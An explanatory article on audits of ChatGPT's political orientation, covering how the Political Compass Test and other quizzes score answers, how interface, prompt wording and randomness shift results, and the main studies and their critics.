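# Political orientation audits of ChatGPT and how interface and prompt change their results

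## What an audit of ChatGPT's politics measures

A political orientation audit is a test in which researchers ask a chatbot or model political questions and score its answers on a political scale, without examining its internal workings. Researchers began auditing ChatGPT within weeks of OpenAI releasing the chatbot on 30 November 2022, mostly by giving it online questionnaires designed to tell people where they stand politically. Most of these researchers have placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left, which in these questionnaires means economically left-wing and socially permissive.

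The scores are easy to quote. It is harder to say what they are scores of, and the trouble starts with the name.

### The product and the models behind it

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. It writes a reply by picking one fragment after another. OpenAI trains language models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and ChatGPT is the website and app it has built around them. OpenAI has changed the models many times since 2022 without renaming the product.

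In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to February 2024 and found twelve studies that had given a language model the Political Compass Test (PCT), a popular online questionnaire. All twelve had tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model that ChatGPT first ran on. But a model like that can be reached either through the consumer interface, meaning the ChatGPT website or app, or through the API, which lets developers' own programs send text to the model.

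When someone types "Should the rich pay more tax?" into the ChatGPT website, OpenAI's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a set of standing instructions about tone, format and conduct that the user normally cannot see. The model also receives anything from earlier in the same chat, any custom instructions the user has written (such as "I'm a nurse in Leeds, keep it short"), and memory, the notes ChatGPT has kept from earlier conversations, which may well include the user's job, union or church.

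Depending on the date, the subscription and the settings, the model that answers may be the user's own pick, a default, or the choice of an automatic router that sends easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length first. The model may also search the web, in which case its answer relies on the pages it finds. Separate programs called filters look for prohibited content and can block the question or the reply.

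A bare API call involves far fewer steps. The developer's program names a model, often a snapshot (a dated, fixed version), and sends only the six words unless the developer adds more. The model's training still shapes the reply.

| | Consumer ChatGPT | Bare API call |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A default, the user's pick or the router's | The one the developer names |
| System prompt | OpenAI writes it and usually hides it | Empty unless the developer writes one |
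| Custom instructions, memory | Present if the user has them switched on | None |
| Earlier messages | The rest of the chat | Only what the developer sends again |
| Web search | Available, sometimes automatic | Off unless the developer adds it |
| Filters | OpenAI runs them around the model | Mostly the developer's job |
| Randomness of the reply | OpenAI sets it | The developer can adjust it on many models |

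These differences can matter a good deal for an audit. If a researcher pastes 62 statements into one chat, ChatGPT answers the fortieth with the 39 earlier answers still in its context, whereas 62 separate API calls carry nothing over. A researcher who uses a personal account may be testing a ChatGPT that has saved information about them. A snapshot lets others repeat the test later on the same model for as long as OpenAI keeps it available, but OpenAI makes no such promise for the website.

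An audit through the API is a cleaner experiment, but the public uses the website. Even OpenAI has not measured everything the website does. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers ChatGPT's text replies but leaves out behaviour tied to web search, because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. System prompts matter enough that researchers have run experiments on them alone.

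### How the Political Compass Test turns answers into a position

The makers of the Political Compass, the website that publishes the PCT, date its start to 2001. They argue that the usual left-right line works for economics but misleads when people also use it for social attitudes, so they added a second axis for those. One of their examples is France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialist Party's.

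The test consists of 62 statements on six themes: country and world, the economy, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The result is a point on a square whose horizontal axis runs from −10 (economic left) to +10 (economic right) and whose vertical axis runs from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). The test uses "libertarian" to mean socially permissive, not in favor of free markets. *PRISM* (2024), a paper on auditing methods, illustrates the four corners with Stalin (authoritarian left), Churchill (authoritarian right), Hayek (libertarian right) and Gandhi (libertarian left). Most audits put ChatGPT in the libertarian left corner.

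The test's makers do not publish the scoring rule. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) inferred it by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website and fitting a set of weights to the coordinates it returned. On 50 held-out sheets, the fitted rule missed the official coordinates by about 0.003 points. The rule is a simple sum in which 18 statements count only on the economic axis, 43 only on the social axis, and one on neither.

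Because fewer statements feed the economic axis, each of them weighs more. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the respondent by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement and by 0.47 for a social one. (Eighteen times 1.11 and 43 times 0.47 both come to about 20, the length of an axis.)

Switching from strong disagreement to strong agreement with "the freer the market, the freer the people" moves a respondent to the right by between 0.75 and 1.38 points, the range that Debevc and colleagues found for economic statements. The same switch on "all authority should be questioned" moves the respondent between 0.36 and 0.57 points towards the libertarian end. Three reversals on typical economic statements therefore move a respondent by a sixth of the economic axis, while moving the same distance on the social axis takes seven reversals on social statements. One statement, to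 the effect that a truly free market needs limits on monopoly-building multinationals, has no effect on the result. Debevc and colleagues checked it by hand on the official site, and the coordinates stayed the same whichever option they chose.

Other researchers use an older unofficial formula. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) uses one that counts 17 economic and 45 social statements, adds a constant for each axis (0.38 and 2.41) and divides the totals by 8.0 and 19.5. Apart from the statement without weight, only one statement is assigned to a different axis in the two versions, so this is a minor concern.

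A larger problem is that nobody has calibrated the centre of the square, (0, 0), to political neutrality or to the views of an average voter, and the statements have barely changed since 2001. A respondent can also land at the centre without holding any moderate views. The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 1B, chose one of the two "strongly" options on nearly four fifths of the statements and still came out near the origin, because its answers pointed in a consistent direction no more often than chance would produce.

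Giving the same answer to every statement can produce an off-centre score. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine economic statements and right-wing on the other nine, so a respondent who does this scores about zero on the economic axis. On the social axis the split is 12 to 31, and the same respondent scores about 4.4 points from the centre, according to the reconstruction by Debevc and colleagues. A chatbot that merely tends to agree, or to disagree, would therefore get an off-centre social score.

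### Other yardsticks

Voting advice applications are election tools that match a user's answers to the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is the best known in this literature. Their great advantage is that they produce a list of parties, which is more concrete than a point in an abstract square, but each result applies only to one country and one election. In one of the first studies of ChatGPT, Hartmann and colleagues gave it statements from these tools (630, according to Gurgurov and colleagues).

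The Pew Political Typology quiz comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It presents pairs of opposed statements, and the respondent picks the closer one even if neither fits well. The quiz then assigns the respondent to a named group within the American public, such as "Solid Liberals". Enough people complained about the either/or format that Pew published an explanation, *Why the typology quiz questions are asked the way they are* (2014). Pew is also more open than the makers of the PCT about how it calculates scores. *How we placed you*, which covers a different Pew quiz about party leanings, describes how Pew derived each question's weight from a March 2016 poll.

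Another method uses opinion polls instead of quizzes. Researchers give the model questions from a real survey, with the original answer options, and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed. According to Gurgurov and colleagues, one collection of such questions, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from American polls. Researchers can then see which people the model's answers resemble, which is more informative than a distance from an arbitrary zero. But the method needs good survey data, so it is mostly available for rich countries.

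Raw scores from different political tests can't be compared directly. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 models several tests. On the left-right axis, the models averaged −3.69 on the Political Compass Test (PCT) and −11.43 on the Political Coordinates Test. The second average is about three times as far left of zero in raw points, but only half as far in standard deviations (1.07, against 2.13 on the PCT), because the models' scores varied much more on that test.

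### Getting an answer at all

People who open the Political Compass Test (PCT) website have agreed to take a side on 62 propositions, but a chatbot has made no such choice. ChatGPT's models have often replied that they hold no political opinions, and researchers handle this in different ways.

A forced-choice prompt makes the model pick one of the listed options and often forbids explanation, for instance with "Only answer with the label." Ten of the twelve studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed used such prompts. An open answer is a reply in the model's own words, and a human rater or another model must then classify the position it takes. A refusal is a reply that takes no position, either by declining to answer or by only describing the views of others.

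That last definition is deliberately wide. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies, from ten models, that had failed to choose a PCT option. They labelled 6% as refusals in the narrow sense, while 63% set out arguments for both sides. The same data could therefore be reported as a 6% refusal rate or as two thirds of the replies taking no side. The PCT has no option for either kind of reply, so the researcher has to drop the statement, ask again or assign some value, and each choice can change the resulting coordinate.

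Röttger and colleagues think that forcing a model to choose a side undermines the audit. If the model would not take a side by default, the side it takes under pressure seems a poor basis for conclusions about it. Pew's defence of its own quiz suggests a reply. A forced choice between two statements is meant to detect a lean, not full agreement, and the lean becomes visible over many questions. This is a fair argument for people, who can be presumed to have some lean before they are polled. But whether a chatbot has a lean at all is in dispute, so Pew's argument cannot settle the question for chatbots.

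### Why one run is not a measurement

The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. The same question can therefore get "agree" once and "disagree" a minute later. Test-retest agreement is how often a question gets the same result when it is asked again under the same conditions.

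Debevc and colleagues calculated how a respondent would score on the PCT by picking all 62 answers at random. The average result is the centre, but single runs have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, so roughly one random run in six would land at −2 or further left on the economic axis. ChatGPT's scores presumably vary less than this, but only repeated runs can show how much less. Averaging a hundred random runs cuts the standard deviation on the economic axis from 2 points to 0.2. Yet Röttger and colleagues judged that six of the twelve studies they reviewed very probably left the model's randomness on and ran each prompt once.

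Repetition cures only half of the problem. Debevc and colleagues split the total variance of a coordinate C over different prompts s like this:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term of the sum is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The second term is how much the average answer shifts when the prompt's wording, language or order of options changes. An auditor who sends one prompt a thousand times will get a very precise estimate of the average for that prompt but learn nothing about the second term.

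Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always choose the most likely option. In tests of Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models, Debevc and colleagues found that this mostly replaced variation between runs with sensitivity to the prompt. A model that had wavered between two answers now gave the same one every time, but a small change in the prompt could switch it to the other. An audit can therefore have perfect test-retest agreement even if replacing a word with a synonym would change its result.

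### Three readings of a score

Suppose an audit has been careful about all of this and reports a position of −4 on the economic axis and −5 on the social one. Readers may interpret these numbers in three ways, and headlines tend to move from the most modest interpretation to the most ambitious.

With enough repeated runs, an audit can establish the modest claim that a model usually gives left-libertarian answers under one prompt, with specific statements, wording and answer options. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers make "local" claims like this, limited to the setting they tested, instead of "global" claims about a model's values. However, few people outside the field care how a model fills in a form.

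They do care about what someone who opens ChatGPT and asks about taxes or abortion will read. OpenAI objects to the PCT because multiple-choice tests cover a narrow slice of everyday use and miss how slant can show up in a conversation. The objection is sound, even though OpenAI has the most to lose from such tests. Evidence about the product's behaviour towards users has to come from realistic questions and from the consumer interface, with its hidden instructions and memory.

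The measured rate of bias also depends on which responses are counted. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real traffic show signs of political bias, and attributes this partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Because this rate includes responses about topics such as recipes and homework, it doesn't show how often answers to political questions are biased. The number of biased responses could also still be large, since 0.01% would be 100,000 a day for a service that answered a billion messages a day.

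The ambitious reading is that an audit measures a stable trait, like a political outlook that the model carries from one situation to the next. Röttger and colleagues discuss an influential view on which this may not make sense, because a language model plays roles, can produce many characters, and has no single set of opinions to find. But they add that developers train chat models towards particular default behaviour, which can be measured. They guess that the models they tested fall somewhere in between, with firm answers on some statements and a spread of answers on others.

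Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, lean further towards the role-playing view. They had seven openly available models, none of them OpenAI's, take the PCT while impersonating 200,000 invented people. Most of the results stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but those of one large model, Llama-3.1-70B, covered 49% of the square. They conclude that such scores are better understood as products of the interaction than as fixed properties of a model. That conclusion may be premature, because a model that impersonates someone when instructed may still have default positions that it returns to without the instruction.

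Auditors can better test whether a lean is a trait by changing things that ought to make no difference, such as the wording of the question, the answer format (tick-boxes or prose) and who appears to be asking. If the lean survives, there is some reason to call it a trait; otherwise the score reflects the prompt. OpenAI also keeps replacing the model, so a lean that is entirely stable in one snapshot could be absent from its successor, and would then not be a trait of ChatGPT.

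## Questionnaire studies of the first ChatGPT models

The claim that ChatGPT is left-libertarian dates from the first six weeks after its release. Most of the early evidence for it comes from tests of GPT-3.5, a family of models that OpenAI has long since replaced. These studies still matter because later auditors reused their quizzes and argued over their results.

Until OpenAI opened an API for the ChatGPT model on 1 March 2023, the website was the only way to use it, even for customers who paid $20 a month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). Earlier audits of ChatGPT therefore ran with whatever hidden instructions and settings OpenAI had in place on the website that week. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* described the new API model, gpt-3.5-turbo, as the same one used in the product. OpenAI also released a dated snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301,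 and promised to support it until at least 1 June. Researchers could now name the exact model they had tested, but others were guaranteed only three months to test it again.

### Four quizzes in a fortnight

David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, posted the first results on 5 December 2022, and UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, covered them two days later. He published a fuller account, *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (Rozado, 2022), in the American magazine *Reason* on 13 December. He had given the chatbot the PCT, the Pew Political Typology quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and the Political Spectrum Quiz, and all four classified its answers as left-leaning. ChatGPT opposed the death penalty and supported abortion, a minimum wage and higher taxes on the rich. It also answered that people who refuse to work should be entitled to benefits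 and that abstract art is valuable. When Rozado asked about its politics directly, it claimed to be neutral.

The blog post *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), on Marginal Revolution, relayed the result, but its author thought ChatGPT's outlook was above all pro-Western, which a quiz with one economic and one social axis cannot show.

Rozado repeated the four quizzes about two weeks later, found ChatGPT closer to the centre, and took this as a sign that OpenAI was moderating it. Rozado counted three of the four quizzes as having moved in the newsletter quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, but only two in the later journal article, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (Rozado, 2023). For that article, Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 tests, 14 of them on the version of 9 January 2023. All but one of the 15 results were left-leaning; the Nolan Test classified ChatGPT as centrist.

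So the move to the centre had lasted less than a month, if it had happened at all. Rozado repeated some tests by hand and saw only mild variation, but the website's usage limits kept him from repeating them enough times to distinguish an update by OpenAI from ordinary randomness.

The fifteen tests were also not fully independent. Six came from a single quiz site, IDRlabs, and one of those was the Spanish version of another. Röttger and colleagues point out that the same site offers a quiz on which of seven Greek gods the user most resembles. Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" to the questions to push ChatGPT into taking a stance. The January version still refused some of the Pew questions, so Rozado used answers from mid-December for that quiz.

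### Voting advice for a chatbot

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, preregistered three experiments, filing their plans in a public registry beforehand, and ran them on the ChatGPT website in December 2022. Their paper is the source of the much-quoted figure of 630 political statements, which is the number of prompts, including repeats. The prompts used 130 different statements: 38 from the German Wahl-O-Mat, used six times; 30 from its Dutch counterpart, the StemWijzer, used once; and 62 from the PCT, used six times.

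For the German experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT to answer only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" and entered its answers into the Wahl-O-Mat for the 2021 federal election. ChatGPT agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and stayed neutral on 13. Its best match was the Greens, at 72.4%. The published answers reproduce the tool's percentages if a party earns one point for matching ChatGPT's answer, half a point when only one of the two is neutral, and nothing for opposite answers.

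Someone who answered "neutral" to all 38 items would, by the same arithmetic, match the Greens at 53% and the Conservatives at 62%. Compared with this baseline, ChatGPT's 72.4% match with the Greens was about 20 points higher, and its match with the Conservatives was about 7 points lower. This is a clear lean, but a smaller one than the 72.4% figure alone suggests.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with German voters, and here the arithmetic misleads. They turned the matches into voting probabilities by dividing each party's match A by the sum over the six main parties:

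p(i) = A(i) / ΣA(j)

On this measure ChatGPT favoured the Socialists by 13.7 percentage points more than the electorate did. But the six matches all lie between 38% and 72%, so the formula gives every party a share not far from one sixth. The Socialists had won only about 5% of the vote, so even a respondent who matched all six parties equally would favour them by 11 points more than the electorate did.

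Their robustness checks are more valuable. They ran the 38 statements five more times, once with identical prompts and four times with a deliberate change.

| Condition | Greens | Socialists | Conservatives | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 72.4% | 67.1% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| Identical prompts again | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Statements in reverse order | 71.1% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 36.8% |
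| "Please respond" and "thank you" added | 78.9% | 73.7% | 48.7% | 31.6% |
| Statements negated | 75.0% | 75.0% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Prompts in Spanish | 71.1% | 71.1% | 56.6% | 39.5% |

The Greens come first or joint first in every row. The test with negated statements is the most informative because the Greens endorse more of the 38 original statements than the Conservatives do. A chatbot that agreed with everything would match the Greens at 63% and the Conservatives at 49%, and so appear to favour the Greens. With the statements negated, it would match the Greens at 37% and the Conservatives at 51%. ChatGPT stayed at 75% for the Greens and 47% for the Conservatives, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain its result.

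The smaller changes in the table are harder to interpret. Asking the identical questions again lowered the match with the Greens by 6.6 points, and adding polite phrases raised it by 6.5. Each condition was run only once, so the results can't show whether politeness had any effect.

A green party again came first in the Dutch experiment, by a narrow margin. ChatGPT gave the same answer as GroenLinks, the Dutch green party, on 14 statements (47%), and the same answer as the Socialists and the Social Democrats on 12 each (40%). These percentages are lower than the German ones because only identical answers counted as matches in the Dutch experiment.

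Hartmann and colleagues again found a left-libertarian position on the PCT. ChatGPT stayed in that quadrant through all five checks, which they took as confirmation. Röttger and colleagues noticed in the same charts that ChatGPT had moved substantially towards the centre in the check that negated the statements.

Some individual answers are odd in ways the totals don't show. All three questionnaires cover cannabis. ChatGPT was neutral on its controlled sale in Germany, opposed legalising the trade of Dutch coffee shops, and agreed with the PCT statement that possession for personal use should not be a crime. A person could hold all three positions, since they concern different policies, but each questionnaire on its own would give a different impression of ChatGPT's stance on cannabis.

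### Ten runs and seven more countries

Rutinowski, Franke and colleagues (2024) at the Technical University of Dortmund thought most earlier auditors were wrong to take each test only once. In *The Self-Perception and Political Biases of ChatGPT*, they repeated every test ten times on the version of 23 March 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5. They opened a new chat for each run and told ChatGPT to pick from the listed options without explaining itself. They do not state outright how they accessed ChatGPT, but they saved the chats with a browser plug-in for downloading ChatGPT conversations, which suggests they used the website.

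Three of the paper's authors divided the work, using different computers and networks in different places. To check whether ChatGPT was echoing its user, they also took the tests themselves, and their results differed from the chatbot's.

ChatGPT's ten runs of the Political Compass Test (PCT) averaged −6.48 on the economic axis and −5.99 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.73. All ten fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. Individual answers rarely switched between agreement and disagreement. For example, ChatGPT rejected a ban on abortion where the woman's life is not in danger in all ten runs, answering "disagree" six times and "strongly disagree" four times.

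They then used the G7 countries' quizzes from iSideWith, a website with separate political quizzes for many countries. These range from 83 questions (Japan) to 154 (the United States). Most can be answered yes or no, and many are about current domestic policy. Over 70 runs, the average was −3.27 on the economic axis and +0.58 on the social one. ChatGPT was still on the left in 65 runs, but 46 of those fell in the authoritarian left quadrant and 19 in the libertarian left.

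The libertarian half of the finding disappeared when the questions changed, even though the model, the researchers and the style of prompt were the same. Rutinowski and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the specific questions or differences in the model's training data about each country. The uneven balance of the PCT's social statements is another possible cause.

### A milder result through the API

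Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023), in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, were among the first to test ChatGPT through the API. On 13 May 2023 they gave seven of Rozado's tests to the 1 March snapshot, using the system prompt to instruct it to select one option. They ran each test 20 times and kept the most frequent valid answer to each question. If two answers tied, they took the more extreme one.

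Most of ChatGPT's earlier left-libertarian lean had disappeared. On the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, it scored 2.8% right-wing and 11.1% liberal, where Rozado had found roughly 30% left-wing and 45% liberal in January. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, its score moved from 75% left-wing and 30% libertarian to 16.9% left-wing and 4.9% authoritarian. Only the Political Compass Test still showed a fairly clear left-libertarian position, at 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian.

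Fujimoto and Takemoto offer two explanations, each for a different part of the data. They suspect that the PCT stands out because it has no neutral option, whereas in English the model had answered most questions on the Political Coordinates Test with "neither agree nor disagree". This is plausible, but it can't explain the fall since January, because Rozado had used the same two quizzes with the same options.

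They attribute the fall to OpenAI's updates, but could not check this because the January version was no longer available by May. Rutinowski and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, since their version of ChatGPT was three weeks newer than the API snapshot but scored more than twice as far left on the PCT. The API test also differed in that it lacked the website's instructions, moved the request to choose an option into the system prompt, and scored only the most frequent answer. If a model answers "agree" eleven times and "strongly disagree" nine times, that rule records "agree", whereas an average would record mild disagreement.

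The choice of tests may also have mattered. Fujimoto and Takemoto dropped some of Rozado's tests because the model gave no valid answer to most of the questions. Even in the Political Coordinates Test, more than 8 of the 20 replies were invalid for each of the statements on legal marijuana, assisted suicide and leaks like Edward Snowden's.

They also gave the model the Japanese edition of the Political Coordinates Test. Its answers were quite different from those in English, as it took sides on most questions instead of staying neutral, but its overall score was almost as moderate, at 11.1% left-wing and 8.3% liberal.

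### One name, many coordinates

The PCT is the only test that nearly all early auditors used, so its coordinates are the easiest to compare. The comparison also includes Motoki et al. (2023), who ran the test in 100 shuffled orders, and *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), which reports figures from 100 runs. Every row below is for a model called GPT-3.5.

| Source | Version | How the score arose | Economic | Social |
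|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Website, December 2022 | Main run | about −7 | about −5 |
| *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* | Website, January 2023 | Published run | about −5 | about −5 |
| Fujimoto and Takemoto | API, 1 March 2023 | Most frequent of 20 answers | −3.0 | −4.8 |
| Rutinowski and colleagues | Website, 23 March 2023 | Mean of 10 runs | −6.48 | −5.99 |
| Motoki et al. | GPT-3.5 | 100 shuffled orders | about −4 | about −4 |
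| Röttger and colleagues, one wording | Snapshot 1106 | Temperature zero | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Röttger and colleagues, another wording | Snapshot 1106 | Temperature zero | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* | GPT-3.5 | 100 runs | −6.59 | −6.07 |

The first two rows give approximate readings from Röttger and colleagues' review. Converting Fujimoto and Takemoto's percentages to coordinates assumes that 100% is the end of the axis.

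Every row is in the same quadrant, but the economic scores range from −7 to −1.5, more than a quarter of the axis, and the social scores from about −6 to about −2. Random variation between runs is too small to explain this spread. The March snapshot and the March website differ by 3.5 points on the economic axis, over three times the standard deviation that Rutinowski and colleagues measured across runs.

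The gap is smaller when counted in answers, since reversing three answers on typical economic statements would nearly account for it. A handful of statements on which the model had no settled answer could make the difference between scoring as a moderate social democrat and scoring as a committed socialist.

Part of the spread comes from differences between model versions. "GPT-3.5" covers at least five versions in the table, from December 2022 to a snapshot that was current in January 2024. The auditors also used different access routes, prompts and scoring methods, usually differing in several of these at once, and the published figures cannot be used to work out how much each contributed to the spread. A single coordinate for GPT-3.5 therefore reflects one auditor's set-up as well as the model.

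### Twenty-four models and eleven tests

By the winter of 2023–24, Rozado had automated the whole procedure. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, scripts gave 11 tests to each of 24 chat models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and repeated each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. The scripts sent each question without chat history and placed it between an opening and a closing phrase, drawn at random from lists of 18 and 28, so that no single phrasing could skew the results. They used either an API or an automated web browser, but Rozado does not report which method the scripts used for each model.

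Rozado then used gpt-3.5-turbo to match each reply to one of the test's options. On a sample of 119 replies, its classifications agreed with Rozado's own in 93% of cases. When a reply fitted no option, the script repeated the question, up to ten times. A third of GPT-4's replies were invalid, mostly because they claimed that it had no political preferences, so its scores reflect only the replies that remained after the script discarded the invalid ones.

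Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrist, as it had classified ChatGPT a year earlier. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, the models leaned left but showed no statistically significant lean towards either the libertarian or the authoritarian end.

Rozado's significance tests treat the 24 models as independent evidence, which overstates the strength of the results because several models came from the same families. Rozado also suggests that some developers may have trained their models on text written by ChatGPT. If so, this training explains part of the agreement between models, although Rozado doubts that it could account for every model in the sample.

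Röttger and colleagues had compared the PCT to a spinning arrow. Rozado argued that the results from the ten repetitions were too consistent for that comparison, since the standard deviation between runs was typically about 8% of the score even though the wrapping phrases changed each time. The evidence supports Rozado on the direction of the scores, and the PCT coordinates that Röttger and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 also stayed in one quadrant. Their criticism is stronger on how far the scores fall from the centre, because a small change to the opening question could double a score.

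Rozado also tried to find out where the lean comes from. In 2022 he had attributed it either to text written by left-leaning journalists and academics or to the people OpenAI had paid to rate answers. Hartmann and colleagues had suggested OpenAI's content filters as another possible cause. One way to separate these causes is to test base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further as assistants. Rozado gave the 11 tests to five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and Meta's Llama 2 series, and they scored close to the centre.

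The base models' results don't establish that training as an assistant creates the lean. Their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. The models gave invalid replies 42% of the time, and when they did seem to choose an answer, the automatic reader and Rozado agreed on which one in only 56% of a sample. Such a model could have a political leaning that the test misses because the model can't fill in a questionnaire. Rozado calls this part of the results inconclusive, which seems right.

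In another experiment, Rozado further trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on text from left-leaning publications and authors and another on right-leaning text, adding synthetic answers of the matching slant to each set. Around seven million word fragments per model were enough to move the two copies to opposite sides of the tests. A modest amount of text can therefore shift a model's answers, but the experiment is not evidence about what OpenAI did in its own training.

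### What agreement between quizzes is worth

The left-leaning part of the finding has broad support. It appeared on the PCT in every study, on election tools from two countries, on most of the iSideWith runs and on most of Rozado's 11 tests. These instruments have different makers and scoring rules and cover different national issues, so a quirk in any one of them cannot explain the result. The few exceptions were the Nolan Test, both times it was used, and the Political Coordinates Test through the API.

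The libertarian result depends much more on the test than the left-leaning one does. It is consistent on the PCT and present on the Political Coordinates Test, but it disappeared on the iSideWith quizzes. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, it appeared in January 2023 but not in either later study. "Left-libertarian" is the PCT's own category, and it is a popular description of ChatGPT partly because the test is popular.

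All of these auditors used forced-choice quizzes, so the format could have produced their results, even if they agreed perfectly. The auditors did not test ordinary requests, such as help with an essay on rent control.

The scores also leave out much of what ChatGPT wrote. In December 2022 it wrote an average of 81 words in reply to each German or Dutch statement, although Hartmann and colleagues had restricted it to three possible answers, and the voting tools used only the chosen answer. Rutinowski and colleagues sometimes had to repeat a question about abortion or gun control before ChatGPT would pick an option. In those cases their coordinates reflect the second reply, which a user who asked only once would not have seen.

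## Experiments that compare forced choices with open answers

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023), published in *Public Choice*, reported that ChatGPT leaned strongly towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. Critics objected that the researchers had tested the wrong model and used a prompt that no ordinary user would write. Other researchers have since examined the second objection by giving models the same political statements with and without pressure to choose an answer.

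### One prompt, sent a hundred times

Motoki and colleagues put all 62 PCT statements into a single prompt. For each statement, they asked for one line containing the statement, the model's own choice among the usual four options, the choice an average Democrat would make, and the choice an average Republican would make. They told the model not to explain its answers. They sent the prompt 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and converted the answers to numbers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree").

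They then bootstrapped the answers to each statement. They drew 100 answers at random from the 100 collected, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so an answer could be drawn several times or not at all. They averaged the 100 draws and repeated the process 1,000 times. The spread of the 1,000 averages shows roughly how much the result would vary if someone sent the same prompt another hundred times, but not how it would change with a different prompt.

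The main result compares the model's own answers with the ones it gave for the partisans:

Default(i) = β₀ + β₁ · Partisan(i) + ε(i)

Default(i) is the model's average own answer to statement i, Partisan(i) is its average answer on behalf of a Democrat or a Republican, and ε(i) is the residual. On standardised data, β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of 62 averages. It was 0.96 for the average Democrat, −0.12 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) for the average Republican, and −0.86 for a "radical Republican". For a "radical Democrat" it was 0.94, almost the same as for an average one, so these correlations show which side the answers resemble but not how far left they are.

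Two of the checks support the finding. On politically neutral questions, the model's own answers correlated strongly with those of both parties. In the British and Brazilian versions, its own answers correlated at 0.98 with a Labour supporter's and 0.97 with a Lula supporter's.

In a third check, the model impersonated a member of the military. Its answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican, although American veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues counted this as further evidence of bias, but it could equally mean that the model is bad at impersonating people. That would undermine the whole comparison, because the model was also impersonating the Democrat and the Republican.

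### The critics and the nearest thing to a reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, with *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. They had asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the same 62 statements without making it choose an option. GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52 (84%), answered 5 directly, and answered the other 5 with a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5, the model in the free version that most people used, refused on 33 (53%) and answered 24 directly.

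Their broad definition of refusal included replies that only described different viewpoints and replies that reported the view of a third party, such as scientists or economists. By that rule, "most economists favor free trade" would be a refusal, though many readers would take it as an answer.

When Narayanan and Kapoor told ChatGPT to pick a multiple-choice option, both models answered directly about 80% of the time. The model in the *Public Choice* paper never refused. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the paper's prompt worked so well because it asked for a rigid output format. A request like that usually means another program will read the reply, and OpenAI has probably trained its models to follow such requests closely.

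They also pointed out that the model tested was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that ChatGPT did not use. The paper's main text uses the name ChatGPT throughout (90 times, according to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*) and leaves the details of the API calls to an online appendix. In a press release, the University of East Anglia said that the team had used "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The team said it chose text-davinci-003 because OpenAI describes ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, which includes that model. The PCT position of about (−4, −4) in the earlier table of GPT-3.5 results therefore comes from text-davinci-003.

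The prompt may have affected the result more than the use of the wrong model did. Colin Fraser, whose posts Birchtree quotes, tried the prompt on ChatGPT itself. It also sided with the Democrat more often when the prompt mentioned the Democrat first, but it sided with the Republican when the order was reversed. Overall, 81% of the time, ChatGPT agreed with whichever party the prompt mentioned first.

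This is a serious problem for the correlations. In the original prompt, the model writes its own choice first and then the two partisans' choices, so reversing the parties may have changed only the partisans' answers. But then those answers are not a reliable standard for judging the model's own. This criticism applies less to the PCT coordinates, which depend only on the model's own answers, although those answers came from the same crowded prompt.

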